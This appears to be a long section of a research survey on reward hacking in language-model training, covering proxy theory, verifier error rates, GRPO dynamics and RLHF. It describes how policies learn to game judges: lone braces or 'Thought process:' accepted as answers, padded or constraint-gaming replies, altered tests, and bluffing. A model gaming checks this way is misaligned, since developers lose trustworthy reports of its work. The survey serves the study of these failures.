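Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best achievable quality depends on the amount of preference data. Their theoretical model treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of responses whose true qualities are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain in quality cannot exceed

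$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. The term with K limits how far selection can go. The best of n normally distributed values grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so quality can rise only with the square root of the KL divergence. The term with M limits what the judge can know. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others.

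This confirms the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues found, where the gain grows roughly in proportion to d. It also gives a relationship between the gain and the amount of data, which the earlier paper could not determine. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%. The KL divergence that developers allow should then grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

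To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The larger proxies gave clearer support for the square root when the labels were noise-free. In every setting, extra comparisons brought sharply diminishing returns.

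The theory does not explain the decline, because its formula is an upper bound that levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM) and does not require quality to fall after that. The experiments are also narrower than those of 2022, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy. And a real reward model does generalize from one response to another, so it can be confidently wrong about responses unlike any it has seen.

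### When a proxy cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask what a proxy would need in order to be entirely safe to optimise. Write J(π) for the average true quality of a policy's outputs and J̃(π) for their average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

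$$\tilde{J}(\pi) > \tilde{J}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower true quality.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1 point, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives every room 1 point is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it then scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3.

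The robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies that differ in what they do has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ordering. Language models, however, assign probabilities to outputs, and those probabilities can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible policies. For the set of all such policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank every policy as true quality does, including ties. The same holds if the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

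Even a judge that ranks every output correctly can reward a change that lowers average quality. Suppose three translations have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0, and the judge scores them 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle one has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 4. A policy that writes the best one half the time and the worst one half the time averages 5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the average score but lowers the average quality. Because reinforcement learning maximises the average score, the gaps between a judge's scores have to be right as well as their order.

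Training on a proxy can still succeed in practice, since this result rules out only a guarantee of success. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even when the proxy and true quality disagree only about policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes this criticism further, arguing that a useful definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specify how low true quality must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking.

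Narrowing the set of policies makes a guarantee easier to obtain but less informative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition by Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, a baseline and the policy optimal for its corrected reward. It proves that the corrected reward is unhackable relative to that pair. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

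### When a KL penalty cannot help

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy among outputs that the judge can score reliably. Whether it can do so depends partly on how often the judge makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish between light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least as fast as some exponential curve as they get larger, and heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential:

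$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(e>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose that errors cause the extreme rewards and that the starting policy's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 increases the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The policy then behaves as before in 99.999% of cases, so true quality hardly changes, but the average reward is much higher. If the chance of a reward above x were e^−x instead, each of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 10.

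Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero. Their proof shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. But they also prove that weakening the KL penalty lets the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

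The judge's errors must be independent of true quality, not just zero on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a judge that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that the judge has overrated.

To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models. Each model scored 30,000 random sequences of word-pieces, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for word sequences with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The team could not search every sequence,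 so more extreme scores may exist.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do not cause true quality to fall, so if light tails are typical, they cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that features that earn undeserved reward also make an output worse. The wrong-language translations fit this account. MetricX scores are bounded, so they have no heavy tail, yet training on them ruined LLaMAX. Limiting the range of a score prevents rare, enormous errors but not a common error that the policy can repeat.

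### Which flaw a policy finds first

These theories do not predict which of a judge's many flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, suggest a simple rule. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

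$$\text{exposure} = N\cdot \hat{p}\cdot \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern.

Lyu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Language models acted as judges, and some accepted absurd responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as correct. The team submitted each of 14 such patterns as the answer to 471 problems to measure its false positive rate, and sampled 4,000 responses from the policy to measure how often the pattern appeared.

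The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward.

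A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers containing it and accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Exposure had a smaller advantage in separating all exploited patterns from unexploited ones. It scored 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false positive rate alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

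In further runs, the two factors favored different patterns. In one, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and the lone brace 69% of the time, but the policy produced the brace nearly four times as often. The brace had an exposure of 4.3, against 1.5 for "Thought process:", and the policy exploited it first, from step 40. In all six runs of this kind, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and the prediction they had recorded beforehand was right in three.

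Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation begins. In the main runs, doubling the exposure halved the time before it began, from around step 140 at an exposure of 2 to around step 70 at an exposure of 4. In those runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps.

A more accurate judge can therefore be easier to exploit. One verifier classified the policy's own answers with 97.9% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, compared with 93.3% for the older model it was built from. But the verifier accepted the lone brace as correct on 63% of problems, and the older model did so on only 13%. When the same three policies were trained on hard problems, they learned to exploit the verifier every time and the older model once.

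Exposure does not predict what happens after the first pattern has spread. In the run with the brace, "Thought process:" began to rise ten steps after the brace did and had replaced it by step 300. Once the brace fills most of the groups that GRPO compares, another response can gain an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than the brace, and the judge did accept "Thought process:" more often.

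### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 of these runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. No pattern took hold on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, even with exposures as high as 9.4. The difference came from how much each accepted response was worth. The judges were equally lenient on both kinds of problem, accepting 14.7% of the bad patterns on each.

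Under GRPO, an accepted response has a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer others in its group. In the version Lyu and colleagues used, an exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only accepted response in a group of eight, but 0.5 if the judge also accepts five correct answers. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems.

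Rejected exploits also matter, because GRPO makes them less likely. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern gains only if its false positive rate is higher than q, the share of all the policy's responses that the judge accepts:

$$\text{expected advantage}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that the judge accepts half the time beats the average response on hard problems, where q is about 0.2, so training reinforces it. On easy problems, where q is about 0.64, the same pattern does worse than an honest attempt, so training suppresses it. Multiplying a pattern's advantage by its frequency separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did, scoring 0.993. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the contrast, but the gap in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from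 a single source.

The experiments cover one small policy of 1.5 billion parameters and patterns that the researchers had planted. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with only two patterns. Without any planting, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. A larger policy might discover flaws outside the 14 patterns, and researchers can't calculate the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of.

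Every judge in the study saw the correct answer, so these runs do not directly test quality estimation. The reasoning behind exposure should still apply, because a pattern that is both frequent and overrated earns reward whatever input the judge receives. But a quality estimator gives graded scores, so the size of the overrating would matter as well as its frequency.

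## Does comparison with ground truth avoid the problem?

Comparison with ground truth removes many of the flaws that policies exploit in learned judges. But it can still reject good outputs, accept bad ones, or check only part of the task.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which typically gives 1 to an output that passes an answer check or a set of tests and 0 to one that fails. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) credits DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 trained this 2025 reasoning model with GRPO on mathematics and programming tasks, rewarding only the outcome, and obtained a frontier-level model at relatively low cost.

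An exact answer check leaves a policy little to exploit because it ignores everything in the output except the final answer. A longer explanation or a more confident tone does not raise the reward, though either might raise the score from a learned judge that evaluates the whole text. A wrong answer also cannot outscore a right one the way the padded whisky translation did under COMET-QE. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, nearly every bad pattern has close to zero exposure. However, the check gives full credit to faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

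### One reference and many good answers

This protection depends on recognising every correct answer, which is hard when the answer is a sentence. BLEU, the standard word-overlap score in translation, is

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, for the two translations of the doctor's advice, with "The doctor advised her against the trip" as the reference.

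| Translation | Words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor advised her about the trip (wrong) | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 49 |
| The doctor recommended that she not travel (right) | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

If GRPO sampled only these two, the wrong translation would get an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. Some versions of BLEU replace the zeros with small values, which would not change the order. Adding a second reference, "The doctor recommended that she not go", would raise the right translation's score from 0 to 81 and leave the wrong one at 49, but a third good wording could still score near zero. A learned metric such as COMET tolerates paraphrase better, but it can miss other faults, like the translations into the wrong language in one of He and colleagues' runs.

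Mathematics has a milder version of the problem. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a string-comparison program that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference is written in the equivalent form (6 − e²)/(6e²). *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by testing three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four training datasets. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, and these agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

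More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. The rules did worse on answers from stronger models, because those models solve complex problems whose answers the rules often fail to match. On a general science dataset, one of the verifiers accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

### How much error can training tolerate?

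Rejecting a correct output is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how GRPO responds to both. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and FPR the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability p, the verifier accepts this share of all its outputs:

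$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p)+\text{FPR}\,p$$

With σ = √(q(1 − q)) as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage is (TPR − q)/σ for correct outputs and (FPR − q)/σ for wrong ones. The gap between them is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

In the simplest version of the model, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

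$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J decides the direction. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs. If it accepts 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the policy improves. If it accepts 80% of wrong ones, J is 0 and training stalls. At 90%, J is −0.1, and training makes the policy worse until it is always wrong.

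Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 steps.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
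| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which the formula can explain. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap in advantage is about 1.6 when the verifier makes only false negatives and about 0.7 when it makes only false positives. The second gap is smaller because the verifier accepts many more outputs, which raises σ.

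The theory also predicts that any verifier with J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly. The experiment does not confirm this, since the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

Plesner and colleagues found smaller losses when they trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and inverted every test result for all outputs in a random share of groups. Without noise, the model passed about 89% of tests on the validation problems. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered this by less than one percentage point and inverting 30% lowered it by two, but at 40% performance dropped substantially. There were only 90 validation problems, and the uncertainty is larger than these small losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

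Inverting whole groups also does fairly little harm. It reverses the sign of every advantage in each one, so if a share s of groups is inverted, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2s of its normal size and keeps its direction. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted the results of individual outputs, a rate of 10% lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about two points, though that figure comes from only two runs.

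If random errors mainly slow training, a developer might compensate by training harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections based on estimated error rates, both of which improved training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

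### Errors that the policy can repeat

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of output rather than err at random, and a policy can learn to produce that output. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly, by building particular errors into the checker. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a variant of GRPO.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned the task almost as well as with an exact checker. False positives did more harm. A checker that accepted near misses taught the models to get close to the right answer, and by about step 50 it accepted almost everything. Because nearly every output then received the same reward, the models had little left to learn from, and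 accuracy levelled off below its normal value.

In two other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and otherwise worked through the sum as before, so accuracy again levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write Python-like code, which was never run, and then make up its output.

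The rule of Rad and colleagues does not predict this collapse. The altered checker still accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 1 and J could not fall below zero, which under the rule means that training might have stalled but could not have reduced accuracy. But the rule uses one false positive rate for all wrong outputs, and in this case wrong outputs with the keyword always passed while the others always failed. As long as some outputs in a group failed, those with the keyword scored above the group's average, so the policy wrote more of them whether or not the sums were right.

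Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A higher error rate did not always do more damage. A checker with a lopsided tolerance around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric one that made strictly more errors caused only a plateau. A developer therefore needs to know which wrong answers a checker accepts, as well as how many.

### When a language model checks the answer

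To recognise more correct answers, Huang and colleagues added a language model that is given the reference, like the Qwen team's judge. Their hybrid verifier applies the rules first and uses this 1.5-billion-parameter model to check only the answers that the rules reject. Following DeepSeek-R1, they then applied GRPO directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid, but the hybrid made training take about a quarter longer.

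Fine-tuning the small model as a verifier improved its results on a fixed test. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at 55.6, below the 57.3 reached with the original model as verifier. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned verifiers were easier to exploit, which agrees with the later finding by Lyu and colleagues that the more accurate of two verifiers was easier to exploit.

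Responses such as empty characters and garbled text easily fooled every verifier tested that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers that output only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports the same weakness in language models used as verifiers. They accepted non-word symbols and stock phrases that open a line of reasoning as correct answers, even when given the reference answer. Fine-tuning on data that included such responses made the models much more robust. The paper also recommends leaving the question out of the verifier's prompt where possible. Huang and colleagues had added the question to give their fine-tuned verifiers more context, so a change meant to improve accuracy may have made the verifiers easier to fool.

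Plesner and colleagues gave the judge a harder task. Instead of running the tests on each program, they had a language model read the code and predict whether it would pass. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge passed 87% of validation tests at its best, compared with 90% for a policy trained on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached only 70%. Each judge was used in a single run, and the two judges differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the number.

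Whether a developer needs a model to compare answers with ground truth depends on the kind of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important when answers are harder to check. The paper notes that one popular training set consists largely of numerical answers from competitions, which suit simple rule-based checks.

### Passing the check without doing the task

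Even an error-free check can be a poor reward if it covers only part of what the user wants. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as a word count or a required format. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three language models rated the reply 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint.

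Training on such checks makes this kind of response more common. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the constraint checks as the reward. On a benchmark with different constraints, the average score for satisfying them rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100. But response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

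Some constraints make a good answer harder to write, which might explain part of the decline. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so training made the model drop content that it could have kept while still meeting them.

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus for responses that look like plausible answers to the request. The measure is the average log-probability that the starting model π₀ gives to the words of the response when it sees the request x without the constraints:

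$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one without them. The ℓ values of these two responses set a lower and an upper limit. A response that satisfies at least one constraint receives a bonus of 0.1 if its ℓ falls between the limits. It keeps only the reward for the constraints if its ℓ is below the lower limit, and receives no reward at all if its ℓ is above the upper limit.

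The upper limit prevents a different exploit. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded high probability without a limit, the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its responses grew to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

With CALIF, quality stayed at 4.6 and the average constraint score rose to 34.6, though this gain was less than half of that from the checks alone. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well. For the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2 to 23.0, while CALIF raised it to 28.8 at the same quality.

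CALIF's bonus depends only on the request and the response, so it is a simple form of quality estimation added to a ground-truth check. Yoon and colleagues compared it with a more familiar form, in which a language model rates each response and those rated above average get the bonus. One version used the starting model as its own judge, and another used the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: constraints | Qwen3-4B: quality |
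|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.2 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| The model itself as judge | 28.1 | 4.6 | 39.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9 | 5.4 | 41.0 | 5.3 |

CALIF satisfied more constraints with both models, but training with the larger judge led to higher ratings for quality. Those ratings may be biased toward the judge-based rewards, because the judges used the same prompt in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation. CALIF also scored highest on all nine measures from three other benchmarks that use rubrics when training Tülu, and on six of them when training Qwen3-4B. CALIF needs no second model during training.

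Programming tests leave a similar gap because they run a program on only a few inputs. A program that is supposed to sort any list can pass by returning stored results for the lists in the tests. A model that can edit files may also be able to change the tests or loosen a time limit. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts such behaviour into 54 types.

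A second model does not reliably catch exploits. Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI collected 517 coding sessions generated by an AI agent and checked by engineers. About half contained an exploit. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 63 out of 100 when it could compare several sessions and 45 when it saw one at a time.

### When guessing pays

A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else also makes a model less likely to answer "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it writes "I don't know". *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues, who made this argument about language models in 2025, and an experiment by Song and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the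 training data, and rewarding refusal only on them, restored the models' tendency to decline them.

Developers can instead subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, which beats the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. Too large a penalty can teach a model to abstain too often. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that answered about 70% of grade-school problems correctly, so the break-even penalty was about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it declined to answer nearly all the problems, including many it could have solved.

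Their main experiments concern claims that a test cannot confirm. A model reads a program and says whether it has a bug. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and running the program confirms or refutes the claim. If it says "correct", no finite set of tests can prove it right. Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" without any check and r for a confirmed bug. On a program with a bug, bluffing always earns b, while looking for a failing input earns r with the model's success rate p. Honesty pays on average if

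$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

One of the models found a valid failing input 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and the abstention task, and no run above the threshold ended in bluffing or needless abstention. But when the reward for bugs was three times the threshold, two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

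Checking the answers improved the models as well as the reward. On logic puzzles just below the threshold, all four runs with a real checker first drifted towards bluffing, then recovered as the models became better at producing valid proofs. When honest attempts were instead rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run collapsed into bluffing. The collapsed models still represented the truth internally, since a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before this training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

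The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds are based on one run above and one run below. Bottman and Oblomkov also deliberately rewarded unchecked claims, so their results do not show how often ordinary training on final answers produces bluffing.

### What an improvement proves about the reward

A model can improve during training even if its reward is nearly worthless. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, found that some models, notably Qwen models, got better at mathematics when trained with random or wrong rewards. This is surprising under the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which a random reward has J = 0 and pushes the policy in no particular direction. When Rad and colleagues ran an experiment at J = 0, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

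Part of such a gain can come from something other than the verdicts. When Plesner and colleagues inverted half of the groups, the test results carried no information on average, but they note that the model still learned something from a separate penalty for badly formatted answers. The gain may also depend on what a model could already do, since reinforcement learning often increases how often a model gives correct answers it could already produce.

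*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a later paper, disputes how far the result extends. According to Egashira and colleagues, performance in its experiments collapsed when random answers replaced the reference answers, and the gains shrank when another model's wrong answers replaced them. The second finding is consistent with a model improving somewhat on wrong references, so an improvement over the starting model does not prove that the references were right.

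A better test is to compare the trained model with one trained on a deliberately uninformative reward, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery. Comparing rewards of different quality also helps. On graduate-level science questions, Plesner and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.0% to 60.0% with an exact check, and to 60.3% when the check's results were inverted for 30% of groups. Each figure is the best result from a single run. On this task, one could not tell from a six-point improvement whether the verifier was exact or wrong 30% of the time.

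## What does human preference feedback add, and where does it mislead?

Human feedback can cover tasks that have no exact check. But people also have blind spots, and a policy trained on their judgments can learn to exploit those blind spots.

### From comparisons to a policy

The procedure that language-model developers use grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid each task's true score from the agent and used people's judgments instead. As the agent acted, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained it to increase the reward predicted by a separate reward model. Meanwhile, a person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model was trained at the same time on all the choices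 so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an allowance for people answering at random 10% of the time.

On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In some games the agents matched or beat agents trained on the true score. In Q*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because people found the short clips confusing.

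In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model trained to imitate reference summaries, which posters had written for their own posts. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the references, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO trained the policy on the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty. The team could then sample from the new policy, collect more comparisons and repeat the process. By the end of the project, they had collected 64,832 comparisons.

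Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate references. Labellers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback, 20% of those from an imitation-only model of the same size, and 23% of the references.

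Part of this gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation for the larger model. After they controlled for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

The comparison also doesn't account for labeling effort. The labels took thousands of hours of work, and the team lacked the resources to spend the same effort on collecting high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that training on human choices beats imitating the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not that it beats imitating carefully written references.

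### What people can judge that other judges cannot

A reward based on similarity to a reference cannot credit an output for being better than the reference. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect for ROUGE, the word-overlap score, by checking how often its ranking of two summaries matched labellers' preferences. The two matched about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation-only models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, when both came from a policy trained on human feedback. The learned reward model still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time.

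References can also be poor. On a dataset of news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked the results by hand.

People can also judge behaviour for which no reference or score exists. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. They had no reward function for a backflip and did not need a demonstration, because a person only had to judge which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

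Human preferences can train an agent better than the true score does. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom learns anything from the score. Labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

People can also test directly whether a text is useful to a reader. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who will never read it. Their labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a labeller who had already read the post might have missed.

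### Why the labels have to be fresh

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all human feedback at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. These agents were maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

For this test, the team generated the comparisons automatically from the true game score, so they contained no human error. But the early clips did not cover what the agent later learned to do. A comparison of an endless rally with a won point could have corrected the reward model, but this version included no comparisons of later clips.

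The same thing can happen with text. Stiennon and colleagues optimised several policies against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured this rise and fall using a gold reward model instead of human judgements.

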